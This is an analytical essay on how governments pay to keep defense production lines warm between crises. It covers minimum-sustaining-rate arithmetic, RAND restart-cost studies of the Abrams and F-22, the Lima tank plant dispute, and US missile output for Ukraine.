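# Warm production lines and minimum sustaining rates: paying to keep surge capacity alive between crises

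## How a minimum sustaining rate is calculated and what it buys

A warm production line can raise its output quickly because its owner keeps it running, usually at a low rate, between periods of high demand. A cold line has stopped, and its workers, suppliers or parts have dispersed. Governments pay to keep lines warm for products such as missiles, ammunition, antidotes and vaccines, which they buy in small numbers in most years but may need in very large numbers in a war or an epidemic. They owe this yearly payment, called the holding cost, whether or not the crisis comes. In return they get a better chance of a surge, a time-limited rise in output that does not convert the civilian economy to war production.

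The cost of keeping a production line warm depends largely on its minimum sustaining rate (MSR), the lowest yearly output at which the producer recovers its fixed costs and keeps the skills it needs. US defense officials estimate this rate product by product. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces with food, fuel, clothing, medicines and spare parts, gives one detailed procedure in its staff instruction *Industrial Capabilities Program (ICP)* (2011). Some European governments use a different kind of contract, paying vaccine makers a regular reservation fee to keep capacity ready and give the government first call on it. The arithmetic is much the same, since somebody has to cover the fixed costs of a plant that sells little.

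### Why peacetime orders do not pay for crisis capacity

Ryder (2016), in *Rare But Ready*, traces the main US program for such products to the autoinjector, a device that delivers a dose of nerve-agent antidote. During the 1991 Gulf War, its manufacturer was nearly unable to meet the military's requirements. An autoinjector plant needs skilled staff, certified equipment and Food and Drug Administration approval, but has few peacetime sales to pay for them. Congress told the Defense Department to find a solution, and the Defense Logistics Agency set up the Warstopper Program, which invests in industrial capacity for such items. The program did not prevent a break in the autoinjector supply. According to Welski (2026), in *Troop Support procures nerve agent antidote, enhances warfighter readiness*, the agency had to negotiate with manufacturers to reopen a supply line in December 2025, under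 a new three-year contract.

The Defense Logistics Agency's *Industrial Capabilities and Warstopper Programs* (2026) lists criteria for the program, including low peacetime and high wartime demand, limited shelf life and long production lead time. Producers will not maintain the capacity without support because peacetime demand is low. The government cannot easily do without that capacity because products that expire are expensive to stockpile, and products that take a long time to make will arrive late if the government waits for a crisis to order them.

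A producer may know about a bottleneck and still have no reason to remove it. Ryder describes a company that was the only supplier of windshields for two Army helicopters and passed every windshield through a single vacuum chamber. The windshields failed more often in the desert than in peacetime flying, and the chamber limited how many replacements the company could make. The company knew this, but its expected sales did not justify a larger investment, although the Defense Department's need for working helicopters did. The company would have paid for the spare capacity every year, while most of the benefit would have gone to the Department in a year nobody could predict.

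Competition and budget pressure also discourage companies from keeping spare capacity. Cancian (2020), in *Industrial Mobilization*, argues that after the Cold War the US government encouraged defense companies to merge and cut costs, and that programs came to aim for peacetime efficiency because unused capacity is expensive. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, adds that the military services buy munitions in boom-and-bust cycles. A company that expands during a boom risks paying for idle machines in the bust, so it waits for firm orders.

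### What decays when a line slows or stops

In 1992 the Army's ammunition command listed the problems its plants met when they restarted lines that had been idle for months or years. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, 1993), a study for the research institute RAND, reproduces the list, which starts with skills. When the Army looked for people to make a 16-inch shell last produced in the 1950s, it found nobody who had ever run the line. New workers need training and often security clearances, and the learning period grows with the number of newcomers.

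Machines tend to break down after long disuse even when caretakers maintain them. Drawings and specifications go out of date, and if engineers made past changes by waiver, the plant may have no record of them. New safety rules may require more distance between the line and its neighbors, so the line has to move. Suppliers may have closed. The producer must then requalify the whole process, which means proving again that its staff, machines, test equipment and component parts yield an acceptable product. For many ammunition items this includes X-raying every unit.

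Electronics are a further weakness of modern missiles. Loidolt notes that commercial microelectronics have much shorter lives than the weapons that contain them, so if a missile line pauses for some years, its chips may no longer be on sale. The producer must then redesign the part and qualify the new version. Lower-tier suppliers, the firms that sell parts or materials to the main contractor's own suppliers, are often the only source of what they make. Loidolt cites a Defense Department study of 35 munitions in which 98 percent of the critical components in the second and third tiers had a single or sole source. A government can therefore pay to keep final assembly warm and still have the line blocked by a small firm that it was not paying. Analysts of a 1982 US mobilization exercise concluded that a six-month surge would barely increase output, because of long-lead components (parts that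 a producer must order many months before final assembly), scarce specialized equipment and subcontractors that were the only source of critical parts.

The Defense Logistics Agency, however, tells its analysts that very few industrial capabilities disappear completely when one line closes, because firms use the same people and machines for other products. The case for paying to keep a line open is strongest where the skills or machines have no other use, or the supplier has no other customer.

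### Two meanings of "warm"

The phrase "warm line" has changed its meaning, which can mislead readers of older documents. Birkler used it in 1993 for a line that makes nothing. The original factory and its critical suppliers keep all their tools and machines in place, and a caretaker staff maintains the equipment, but the production workers leave. The government pays a recurring "rent" on the tools and buildings, and if it restarts the line, it also pays to train a new workforce. The time to restart depends on how long the slowest parts take to arrive, how long fabrication and assembly normally take, and how long it takes to hire and train workers.

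Birkler treated low-rate production as a separate option. It preserves human skills as well as equipment, but it is often costly because the plant was designed for a higher rate. By 2011 the Defense Logistics Agency was using "warm" for low-rate production, meaning a line that produces just fast enough to keep its critical capabilities intact. The term has that meaning here, except where an older source uses it for an idle line.

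Caretakers can maintain the machines on an idle line, but they cannot keep welders in practice or give chip suppliers a reason to stay in business, as low-rate production can. Birkler gives warship reactor parts as a case for low-rate production. If production stopped and the staff dispersed, it could take several years to assemble and qualify a new workforce. Normal assembly would add about five years, so the first ship might be ten or more years away. For a product that general machinists make from common steel, an idle line with good records could be enough, at a fraction of the price.

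### The Defense Logistics Agency's procedure

Under the 2011 instruction, the agency normally studies a product's MSR only if the product meets a national security requirement, the capability will continue to exist, and the next generation of equipment will still need the product. Late deliveries, quality faults and obsolete components count as ordinary vendor problems and do not qualify. The responsible manager must first look for a simpler answer, checking for other suppliers, near-identical products, and whether the endangered capacity exceeds what defense needs. Better payment terms, a multiyear contract, or the removal of an export restriction might also save the line. The agency's stated aim is to keep its military customers supplied at the lowest cost, and the instruction explicitly excludes preserving a particular company or industry as a goal.

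In the study proper, analysts first assess whether the capability would really disappear. They ask whether a specific skill, process or machine depends on the rate of activity, whether the firm could rebuild its workforce, whether the process gives good quality at different rates, whether tools and materials would be available later, and whether anyone has restarted the activity after an earlier interruption. The government acts only if the time or cost of rebuilding the capability would prevent the Defense Department from meeting its mission needs.

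If the capability passes that test, the analysts compare ways of dealing with the threat. Continued production is only one of them.

| Option | What the government does | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Lets the capability go | The current need is ending and the future need is unclear |
| Foreign sources | Buys from a reliable supplier abroad | No law reserves the product for domestic makers |
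| Substitutes or new technology | Adopts another product or another way of making it | A usable equivalent exists or is close |
| Lifetime buy | Buys and stores every unit it expects to need | It can forecast the need, and the product keeps |
| Smart shutdown | Closes the line but stores tools, records and critical materials | It may want the same or a similar product later |
| Bridge contract | Orders a set rate of output across a gap in demand | It expects demand to return |
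| MSR contract | Stretches out orders so that the line stays warm | It needs the current product and has room for the stock |
| Fixed costs only | Covers the plant's fixed costs without buying extra units | Demand is below the MSR and more stock would be surplus |

Next comes the financial analysis. The analyst asks the company for the product's yearly fixed costs, such as rent, insurance and salaries, which do not change with output. The analyst also needs the variable cost of each unit, mostly direct labor and materials, and the selling price. The formula is an ordinary break-even calculation:

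**MSR = fixed cost / (price − variable cost per unit)**

Each sale contributes its price minus its variable cost toward fixed costs, an amount called the contribution margin. The MSR is the number of units the producer must sell in a year for these margins to cover its fixed costs.

All three inputs come from the producer, which has an interest in the result. The agency tells analysts to question the figures and, if necessary, negotiate agreed ones. But according to the Defense Department's training notes for program managers, *Achieve Stable and Economical Production Rates*, managers will depend on industry for MSR estimates and have limited ability to assess their accuracy. The notes also quote a broader industry definition, which adds retaining critical skills, processing technology and supplier support to the financial minimum. Those additions are reasonable in principle, but they give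 a producer more grounds for claiming a high rate.

A plant may still have machines left over from a period of higher demand, and their upkeep inflates both the fixed costs and the MSR. To correct for this, the agency recommends that the analyst work with the company to identify a smaller set of machines and then recalculate. Earlier studies called the result the "adjusted cost basis."

The analyst then compares the MSR with forecast demand from all customers. The line needs no support unless demand falls short of the MSR, in which case somebody has to make up the difference. According to Loidolt, the Javelin anti-tank missile reached its MSR only through the combined orders of the Army, the other services and foreign buyers, so a line's survival can depend on another government's decision to buy.

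The analyst then tests the return on investment by dividing the value of the benefits by the cost of the MSR contract. A ratio of one or more supports going ahead. The benefits include avoiding price rises, urgent delivery costs and the cost of rebuilding the capability. They also include the stock that the contract produces, which the agency counts at a ratio of 1:1 before adding anything else. This makes the test rather weak, because a contract that buys units at their normal price passes the test on the value of those units alone, whether or not anybody needs the production line.

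In practice, a separate cap limits MSR contracts. The agency may sign one only if the resulting surplus, added to all other war reserves, does not exceed the reserve requirement the military services have validated. Exceptions need the approval of the agency's senior procurement executive. Staff must keep the surplus apart from ordinary inventory and release it mainly for contingencies or humanitarian needs. Once the reserve is full, the agency can no longer keep the line warm by buying more and has to consider paying only the line's fixed costs.

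### An invented example

Suppose a plant makes one product. Its fixed cost is $20 million a year, and each unit sells for $50,000 and has a variable cost of $30,000. (These figures are invented.) Each sale contributes $20,000 toward the fixed cost, so the minimum sustaining rate is $20 million divided by $20,000, or 1,000 units a year.

Now suppose the government needs only 400 units. They contribute $8 million toward fixed cost and leave $12 million uncovered. The government can pay the $12 million directly, or it can reach the MSR by buying another 600 units for $30 million. The $18 million difference is the variable cost of those 600 units. A government that has already decided to keep the plant open can therefore add to its stock at $30,000 a unit instead of $50,000, which is worthwhile only if it will use the units before they expire.

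A short shelf life can also help keep the line running. A reserve of 3,000 units that last five years needs 600 replacements a year, which equals the gap, so the government could keep the plant at its MSR indefinitely without exceeding the cap. If the units last thirty years, the same reserve needs only 100 replacements a year, and most of the gap returns once the reserve is full.

The government could also pay a higher price per unit. At $80,000 a unit, the contribution rises to $50,000 and the MSR falls to 400, which equals demand. The government pays an extra $30,000 on each of 400 units, or $12 million, the same sum as before. A low MSR can therefore reflect either a high price or an efficient plant. The MSR is also sensitive to errors in the producer's figures. If the true variable cost is $35,000 instead of $30,000, the MSR at the original price is about 1,333, a third higher.

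Suppose finally that the producer disposes of surplus machines and cuts its fixed cost to $12 million. The MSR falls to 600.

| Way of keeping the line open | Yearly cost beyond the 400 units needed | Extra units |
|---|---|---|
| Full plant, buy up to the MSR of 1,000 | $30 million | 600 |
| Full plant, pay the fixed-cost gap | $12 million | 0 |
| Smaller plant, buy up to the MSR of 600 | $10 million | 200 |
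| Smaller plant, pay the fixed-cost gap | $4 million | 0 |

The smaller plant costs less in every row, so an analyst who looked only at the MSR would choose it. But the machines removed to shrink the plant may be the ones that a surge needs. If the full plant could make 3,000 units a year in an emergency and the smaller one 1,500, the government would save $8 million a year in fixed costs but lose half of its emergency output. The break-even formula doesn't account for that loss because it calculates only what it costs to keep the producer solvent, whether or not the producer can surge.

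### Sustaining, economical and maximum rates

A buyer therefore needs more than one production rate. The Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation* (2017) requires program offices to report three yearly figures in their budget documents, including the MSR. It defines the MSR more loosely than a break-even point. The MSR can be the rate that keeps lines open and suppliers responsive, the quantity that avoids start-up costs after a break in production, or the quantity that the contractor will accept at a reasonable cost. A plant could have a different number under each definition.

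The economical rate, or 1-8-5 rate, is the most efficient output with existing or planned plant and tooling when the factory works one eight-hour shift, five days a week. The maximum rate is the most the contractor can produce with existing or planned tooling, using as many shifts as it can. The surge potential without new construction is the difference between current output and the maximum rate. A line at its MSR may be running well below its 1-8-5 rate, in which case it can raise output somewhat without adding a shift, if the contractor can find the workers and parts.

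Cancian found that running three shifts rarely triples the output of one, because some machine or building reaches its limit first. The Apache attack helicopter, for example, had a maximum rate of 144 a year, 47 percent above its 1-8-5 rate of 98. Across the major programs with usable data, replacing the whole inventory would take an average of 14.4 years at the 1-8-5 rate and 8.7 years at the surge rate, including the time needed to speed up. The budget documents don't give this time, so Cancian used the reported lead time for repeat orders, which ranged from two months to four years and probably understates the delay.

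The reported rates should be treated with some caution. Cancian found an Army trailer program with a maximum rate four times its 1-8-5 rate, which is impossible in a 24-hour day. A satellite program had entered yearly figures as monthly ones, so it appeared able to build 48 large satellites a year. Other offices seemed to have just multiplied the 1-8-5 rate by three. The Army Procurement Research Office studied the same problem in an undated report, after buying offices had struggled to determine production rates and understand the definitions. A maximum rate in a budget document is best read as an upper limit for one factory. It gives little indication of when the factory would reach that rate or whether its suppliers could keep up.

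### When the holding cost is worth paying

Officials who run the Warstopper Program compare it to an insurance policy, and the comparison suggests a simple test. A yearly holding cost is worth paying if

**holding cost < yearly chance of a crisis × loss avoided**

The loss avoided is how much less the crisis would cost with a warm line than with a cold one. It is smaller than the total loss from the crisis, and it is zero if the surge arrives too late to matter. In the invented example, paying the fixed-cost gap takes $12 million a year. To be worth its cost, the warm line has to avoid a loss of more than $240 million per crisis if the yearly chance of a crisis is 5 percent, or more than $1.2 billion if the chance is 1 percent.

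The test assumes that the government cares only about average outcomes. Households buy insurance that costs more than their average losses because a single large loss would ruin them, and a government might reasonably pay extra to protect against military defeat or a deadly epidemic. When the government buys stock to keep a line open, the holding cost is the price minus the value of the units. For the 600 extra units, that could be most of the $30 million if they will expire unused.

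The holding cost is the easiest quantity in the test to measure because it appears in a contract, although it rests on the producer's own figures. Analysts can estimate the cost and time of restarting a cold line from past restarts of similar products, such as the aircraft programs in RAND's data. The chance of a crisis is a matter of judgment. So is much of the loss, because its largest parts are lives and military outcomes. The quantity a crisis would require is also uncertain. An official in Ryder's account says that vendors could respond if the agency forecast demand accurately and gave them notice, but that it can never forecast that accurately.

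The program's own measure of success leaves out these difficulties. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Warstopper Program* (2024) examined this measure, a return on investment with a target of 4:1. The program reported more than 10:1 for fiscal year 2022. The ratio compares the cost of buying and storing a quantity of material with the cost of contracts that give access to the same quantity. GAO pointed out that this measures cost avoidance. It can show that access is cheaper than a stockpile for a government that has already decided it must have one or the other, but the ratio would be the same whether the chance of war was one in ten or one in ten thousand. GAO also found that the program's six goals, one of which was "Information Technology," were not outcome-oriented, and that the program had no quantified performance targets for judging its results.

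Officials can measure lead time without predicting a war. Ryder reports that a transmission forging for the Bradley fighting vehicle depended on a special steel with a lead time of about 571 days. The Warstopper Program paid to have forgings made in advance, and the wait fell to 77 days. Officials later judged that investment too risky because the forgings fitted only one vehicle, so they moved the money to raw ingots of the steel. Ingots saved less time, about nine weeks on average, but a producer can cut them to size for any part that uses the steel, so the purchase does not depend on guessing which vehicle will need parts in the next crisis.

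## The Abrams tank plant and the F-22 line: is it cheaper to slow down or to close and restart?

A government that expects to need a product again in a few years can keep the line running slowly until then, or close it and restart it later. Two RAND studies of the costs seem to contradict each other. In a 1993 calculation for the Abrams tank, closing the line was cheaper for any gap longer than 20 months. A 2010 study of the F-22 fighter found that slow production would cost less than a two-year closure. The Army and Congress began arguing over the same choice in 2011, when the Army wanted to pause work at the only US tank plant.

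### What aircraft restarts have cost

Birkler's 1993 study drew on 11 programs for aircraft, helicopters and one missile. Manufacturers had closed and restarted seven of the lines. Three other programs had only proposed a restart, and for the last one the study had only a description of the shutdown work. On average, the first unit off a restarted line took about half as much production labor as the program's original first unit, with a range of 29 to 82 percent. One-time labor, such as setting up tools, was about a tenth of the original amount, but only two programs had usable records, and one of those had only proposed a restart.

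Half the original first-unit labor can still be more than the line needed per unit just before it closed, because the first unit of any program is unusually slow to build. Planners describe the improvement after the first unit with a learning curve, on which labor per unit falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. In Birkler's data, production labor fell by about 20 percent per doubling in the original runs and by only about 12 percent after a restart.

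Suppose the first unit of a new program takes 100 hours (an invented figure). If the hours per unit fall 20 percent each time total output doubles, the hundredth unit takes about 23 hours. If the line then closes and restarts at Birkler's averages, the next unit takes 52 hours, and workers must build about 90 more to get back to 23. A restarted line is therefore much cheaper than a new program, but for a long time it is more expensive than a line that never stopped.

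The length of the gap had no measurable effect on recurring costs after the restart, though it did affect one-time costs. Contractors told the researchers that any loss of proficiency happens in the first year or two after a line closes. If they are right, a government that has already kept a line closed for two years gains little by hurrying to reopen it.

Birkler gave three caveats. First, the data covered only a few kinds of system, and their makers had done little at closure to ease a later restart. Second, Birkler had no information about restarting a line whose original manufacturer had gone. Third, the companies had all been able to hire trained or easily trained workers, which might not be possible if a whole industry declined. The third seems especially relevant to tanks. Aircraft workers who lose their jobs may find similar work at another aircraft plant, but the United States now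 has only one plant that assembles tanks.

A smart shutdown can be cheap. Rockwell spent about $10 million of its own money to store special tools from the B-1A bomber, and estimated that this saved about $1 billion in tooling for the later B-1B. Most of the other items contractors considered essential, such as drawings, test data and supplier lists, cost little to keep. But companies have little reason to pay for storage when production may never resume, so Birkler recommended that the government fund it in the last production contract.

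### The tank calculation

Birkler's main example of slow production was the Abrams. Bringing closed tank factories back to high-rate production would cost roughly $1 billion. The lowest rate that would keep the line open was about ten tanks a month, at $5 million each, or $50 million a month. After 20 months the government would have spent as much on slow production as on a restart:

**break-even gap = cost of restarting / monthly cost of staying open**

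Very rough calculations for other systems gave break-even production gaps of one to two years. Closing is generally cheaper if the expected gap is longer than that, provided the government pays for full preparation and keeps a small team in place.

The example counts the full price of every tank as a cost of staying open, which is correct only if the Army has no use for the tanks. If the Army valued each tank at half its price, the net cost would fall to $25 million a month and the break-even gap would double to 40 months. If it valued each tank at full price, staying open would cost nothing extra. The example also omits the cost of closing the plant and maintaining it while closed. Including that cost would lengthen the break-even gap somewhat.

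### The F-22 calculation

In 2008 the Air Force was buying 20 F-22s a year and had no firm plans beyond the current contract. RAND's *Ending F-22A Production* (2010), by Obaid Younossi and colleagues, uses 2008 data to compare four options, three of which deliver 75 more aircraft.

| Option | More aircraft | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Average per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close for good | 0 | $0.4 billion | – |
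| Continue at 20 a year | 75 | $13.0 billion | $173 million |
| Warm production: 5 a year for three years, then faster | 75 | $16.0 billion | $213 million |
| Close, then restart after two years | 75 | $17.0 billion | $227 million |

Closing and restarting the F-22 line costs $4.0 billion more than continuing at the full rate. Only $434 million of that pays for work specific to the gap, such as storing tools, rehiring workers and requalifying suppliers. About $2.6 billion, in RAND's middle case, comes from airframes, electronics and engines costing more because workers have lost practice and the first new orders are small.

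Warm production avoids most of the lost practice, and its airframes, electronics and engines cost only about $0.9 billion more than under continued production. But it keeps the line open for seven years instead of four to build the same 75 aircraft. Most of its $3.0 billion penalty comes from engineering support, spares and similar items, many of which the Air Force must buy every year of production, however few aircraft it orders. These costs correspond to the fixed costs in the MSR formula.

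RAND also asked the prime contractors how a two-year gap would affect the roughly 1,000 firms that supplied them directly. Their answers, scaled up from a sample, indicated that about 20 percent of suppliers were at high risk, meaning at least an even chance of a problem that would compromise their availability. Among electronics makers the figure was 44 percent. The contractors expected very few suppliers to go out of business, but worried more that skilled workers, processes and tools would no longer be available for F-22 parts. About 63 percent of the suppliers also worked on the F-35 fighter, which would help them survive a gap but might leave them without capacity for F-22 work afterward.

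These figures are opinions from companies that stood to gain from continued production. Lockheed Martin and Boeing were reluctant to let RAND question their suppliers directly, saying it would complicate later negotiations. The survey also left out suppliers below the first tier.

### Why the answers differ

The two studies hardly disagree about restarts, since the F-22 study took its estimates of lost practice from Birkler's data. They differ mainly in what they assume the government wants. In the tank example, the Army needs no tanks during the gap, so the full price of any tanks built then counts as a cost of keeping the plant open. In the F-22 comparison, the Air Force wants 75 more aircraft and will certainly buy them. All three production options deliver those 75, so the value of the aircraft cancels out and the options differ only in how inefficient their schedules are.

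Suppose instead that the Air Force had wanted no more F-22s for the time being. Building five unneeded aircraft a year would have cost more than $750 million a year for airframes, electronics and engines alone. The $434 million of work specific to closing and restarting is less than seven months of that spending. The lost practice would still be expensive, but the Air Force would pay for it only if it restarted the line. On those assumptions, the F-22 case is much like the tank's, and closing the line is cheaper for any gap a planner would seriously consider, unless a restart is nearly certain.

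The estimated costs of warm production and restart for the F-22 are also fairly close, differing by $1 billion, or about 6 percent, and many of the inputs are uncertain. In 2009 the Air Force raised its count of the tools that a restart would require, which would have widened the difference, but RAND could not validate the new figures and left them out.

Neither calculation includes the value of getting equipment sooner. RAND's warm and restarted F-22 lines follow the same schedule from 2012, with orders for 5 aircraft, then 10, then 20, so the comparison leaves out the benefit of a warm line being able to speed up sooner. The major aircraft Birkler studied took about three years from the restart contract to the first delivery. That delay matters little if the government is replacing old aircraft on a timetable, but it could matter a great deal in a war.

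### What the government would pay for two years

The Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for the U.S. Tank Industrial Base* (1993) examined how long the United States would need to reach a surge rate of 120 tanks a month, which would require two assembly lines working several shifts.

| Option | Cost, 1994–1998 | Yearly cost afterward | Time to surge rate | Cost of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
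| Close and preserve the line | $0.34 billion | $40 million | 72 months | $1.11 billion |
| Upgrade older tanks | $2.21 billion | $650 million | 56 months | $0.53 billion |
| Build 10 new tanks a month | $3.83 billion | $740 million | 47 months | $0.60 billion |

The two active options assume that foreign governments order another 120 tanks a year. Building new tanks slowly costs $700 million a year more than preserving a closed line, and reaches the surge rate 25 months sooner. If the chance of needing such a surge is 5 percent a year, the open line must avoid a loss of $14 billion to pass the insurance test. It saves about $0.5 billion on the surge. The other $13.5 billion would have to come from having the tanks two years earlier, or from the Army's use of the 120 tanks it receives each year in the meantime.

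Even the open line needs almost four years, which the Congressional Budget Office noted was longer than any likely contingency. An open tank line therefore insures against a slow build-up by a new rival but would do little in a war that started next month. The office thought such insurance might be worth buying for a few years, until events in the former Soviet Union became clearer. It also described a cheaper option, under which the Army would upgrade about 60 tanks a year for $250 million.

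Upgrading tanks replaced almost every major component except the engine and transmission, so the makers of those two parts got no new production from it. The Defense Science Board's *Tracked Vehicle Industrial Base* (1994) found that the engine plant was the main near-term weakness. Some spare parts were available only from Textron, which ran the plant. The board, which advises the Defense Department, recommended about $9 million a year for engineering support, a one-time $6 million to shrink the plant, and the transfer of $20 million a year of overhaul work from an Army depot. GAO's *Industrial Base* (1993) reported that eight of 14 Abrams subcontractors were unsure whether they could keep their ability to make tank parts, even while tanks were still in production.

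### Lima, 2011 to 2013

By 2011 the only US tank plant was in Lima, Ohio. The government owns it and General Dynamics runs it. Most of the Army's work there was rebuilding old Abrams tanks to a newer standard, for about $6 million each, according to GBH's *Plant pleads to stay afloat but Army says no tanks* (2012). The Army said it would soon have all the tanks it needed. It wanted to pause orders from 2013 until 2017, when it expected a new version of the Abrams to be ready.

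In May 2011 the Army estimated that closing the Abrams line for three years and restarting it would cost $800 million. General Dynamics put the cost at $1.3 billion, according to a trade-press report reposted by Atkins (2011). In March 2012 Army Secretary John McHugh gave a range of $600 million to $800 million and compared it with $3 billion to keep the plant running at 70 tanks a year, according to another report reposted by Atkins (2012). On McHugh's figures, the net saving from closing and restarting was $2.2 billion to $2.4 billion, though news stories often presented the full $3 billion as the saving.

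Other published figures do not match these well. The Toledo Blade's *Lima tank plant faces risk of 3-year production hiatus* (2012) put the cost of the shutdown alone at $600 million to $800 million. Reopening would cost another $400 million by the Army's estimate, or nearly $1 billion by the company's. The $3 billion figure is also hard to reconstruct. General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, spoke of "280 tanks that we simply do not need," or four years' worth at 70 a year. At $6 million each, they would cost about $1.7 billion.

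The table shows how much these differences change the break-even gap under Birkler's formula, using the 2011 restart estimates and two possible costs of staying open.

| Yearly cost of 70 tanks | Restart costs $800 million (Army) | Restart costs $1.3 billion (General Dynamics) |
|---|---|---|
| $750 million ($3 billion over four years) | 13 months | 21 months |
| $420 million (at $6 million a tank) | 23 months | 37 months |

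A pause of three to four years is clearly longer than three of these gaps and about as long as the fourth. So if the Army really had no use for the tanks, closing was cheaper or at worst cost about the same, even with the company's higher restart estimate. With the Blade's larger combined figures for shutdown and reopening, the cheaper option would depend on which yearly cost was right.

Congress rejected the pause. In May 2011 a House subcommittee proposed $272 million for roughly 60 tanks, according to the Office of Congressman Mike Turner's *Turner commends inclusion of funds in NDAA to keep Lima tank plant*. The final sum for fiscal year 2012 was $255 million, which the Blade said would upgrade 46 tanks. For 2013 the House wanted $181 million and the Senate $91 million. The defense bill that President Obama signed in January 2013 contained $136 million, as KTAR's *Army will keep tanks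 rolling out of Ohio plant* reported. But by April an Army general had told Congress that it had provided $181 million for another 20 to 24 tanks. The two figures may differ because Congress authorizes spending in one bill and funds it in another.

That was far fewer than the 70 tanks a year McHugh had said the plant required. General Dynamics had asked for only 33 in March 2012. Both numbers could be right if other customers filled the rest of the plant, as the Army expected. Army officials told the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review that Saudi and Egyptian tank orders, together with Stryker and Israeli Namer vehicles, would keep Lima working until 2016 or 2017. Supporters of the plant replied that foreign orders are unpredictable and need State Department approval. In 1994, the Defense Science Board had similarly listed independence from foreign sales among the defense industry's needs.

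The Army did forecast enough orders to keep the plant open. *Budget cuts mean Army must consider where it will buy weapons* (Lopez, 2013) reports that the Army was then building 67 tanks from the 2012 budget, enough to keep the plant busy through December 2014. With the additional tanks, foreign sales and other vehicles, the plant would be secure until at least 2018. This partly supports each side. The money from Congress covered the early part of the planned pause, when the plant would have been short of Army work. But foreign customers and other vehicles were expected to provide much of the work after 2014, as the Army had said they would. Because the plant stayed open, neither restart estimate was tested.

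### Insurance or local spending

Supporters defended the spending as insurance. The Lexington Institute, a think tank that campaigned for the plant, argued in *Why The Army Is Wrong About Closing Its Only Tank Plant* that the president's defense guidance called for an industry able to reverse decisions and regenerate capabilities quickly. Lima's mayor pointed out that nobody earns a degree in building Abrams tanks, and feared that laid-off workers with these unusual skills would leave town. General Dynamics said that many of the tank's roughly 880 suppliers were small companies, and that some made parts only for the Abrams.

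The institute's *Shutting Down Army Tank Plant May Be A Bad Idea* added that the Army's $800 million looked low compared with the $1.1 billion restart cost in the 1993 study. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 1993 figure was the cost of reaching 120 tanks a month, whereas 70 tanks a year is about six a month. Nelson Fisk, an analyst at the consultancy IHS, told the Blade that General Dynamics could still produce a tank after three years without building any.

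The Army's stock of tanks supports arguments both for closing the Lima plant and for keeping it open. The Army had more than 2,300 Abrams tanks with its forces and roughly 3,000 more parked in the California desert, so it was unlikely to run short of hulls. But the stored tanks were older models, and Lima was the place that could rebuild them, so the country might badly need the plant in a long war even if it needed no new tanks.

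The other reading is that Congress was protecting a contractor and its workforce. The Center for Public Integrity's *The Army tank that could not be stopped*, published in July 2012, reported that General Dynamics' employees and political action committee had given $5.3 million since 2001 to members then serving on the four committees that decide defense spending. Donations rose around several of the votes and hearings that affected the tank. The company replied that it gives when members hold fundraisers, and that these tend to cluster. Of the 173 House members who signed a letter against the pause, 137 had received its donations.

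This is evidence of access and shared interest, but it does not show that the donations changed any votes. A company that makes submarines and radios as well as tanks has many reasons to give to defense committees. The signers were not mainly protecting local jobs either, since fewer than a quarter came from Ohio, Michigan or Pennsylvania, the states where a halt would have hit subcontractors directly.

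Lima nonetheless illustrates the objection that warm lines tend to become subsidies. Congress added money for the plant two years in a row over the Army's objections. The company that runs the line supplies many of the cost estimates. Its workers and suppliers know what they will lose if the line stops, while taxpayers would barely notice the savings. And since a crisis could always come next year, no one can show that a payment was wasted.

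We think the insurance case for Lima was plausible but not argued fully enough. The public dispute was mostly about jobs, suppliers and the cost of a restart. An insurance case would also have needed an estimate of how many tanks a crisis might require, how soon, and how much sooner an open line could deliver them. In 1993 the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that an open line could deliver tanks about two years sooner. A payment can help a congressional district and still buy something useful, so the local benefits do not show whether it is worthwhile. But they are a good reason to give such payments an end date and to require evidence, before each renewal, of which skills or suppliers would otherwise be lost.

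## Four missiles sent to Ukraine: Stinger, Javelin, GMLRS and Patriot PAC-3 MSE

Unlike Lima, several US missile lines had to raise output quickly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States gave Ukraine thousands of missiles from its own stocks and then tried to replace them. By 2024, output of the Patriot PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, had doubled. Output of the Guided Multiple Launch Rocket System (GMLRS), an artillery rocket with a range of about 70 kilometers, had risen by 40 percent. But Javelin anti-tank missile output had risen by only 14 percent, and the Army was still waiting for the Stinger anti-aircraft missiles it had ordered in May 2022.

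Loidolt compares these four missiles and concludes that orders and investments from before the invasion explain the differences better than the emergency money that followed. If that is right, governments have to pay for surge capacity in advance. But the four cases give less support to doing so by holding a line at its MSR.

### How the comparison works

Loidolt began with a Defense Department press release from September 2024. It listed production increases for several weapons alongside $5.3 billion of spending on US production capacity, which implied that the spending had caused the increases. But a press release about achievements leaves out the weapons whose output did not grow, and without them nobody can tell whether the spending raised output.

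The study therefore covers both kinds. Loidolt chose four guided missiles that the United States had given Ukraine before 2024 and that officials or manufacturers had wanted to produce faster. The Army manages all four, which rules out differences between the military services as an explanation. For each missile, Loidolt compared purchases with reported production rates from 2002 to 2024, then traced what had helped or delayed production.

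Neither the complexity of the weapons nor slow contracting explains the pattern. The PAC-3 MSE is newer and more advanced than the Javelin and has more electronics, yet its output grew much faster. Congress provided five rounds of emergency funding between 2022 and 2024 and let the Defense Department skip competitive bidding on Ukraine-related contracts. Officials could also place orders before settling the final terms, and they ordered the Stingers within 20 days of receiving the money.

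Loidolt acknowledges that the four missiles are not a random sample and are not perfectly comparable. With so few cases, no statistical test could separate one cause from another, so the argument depends on the detail of each case. Another weakness is that the production rates come from Army budget documents, the same kind of source in which Cancian found impossible entries. The rates also describe what a plant could make, which may differ from what it did make.

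Actual output figures are available for three of the four missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production for Ukraine* reproduces them from the Defense Department's release.

| Missile | In use since | Orders before the invasion | Monthly output, 2022 | Monthly output, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger | 1981 | No US purchase for 18 years, some foreign orders | Not in the release | Not in the release | – |
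| Javelin | 1996 | US and foreign orders that together reached the MSR | 175 | 200 | +14% |
| GMLRS | 2005 | Over 26,000 in 2017–2021, US and foreign | 833 | 1,167 | +40% |
| PAC-3 MSE | 2015 | Over 1,000 for the US Army in 2015–2021 | 21 | 42 | +100% |

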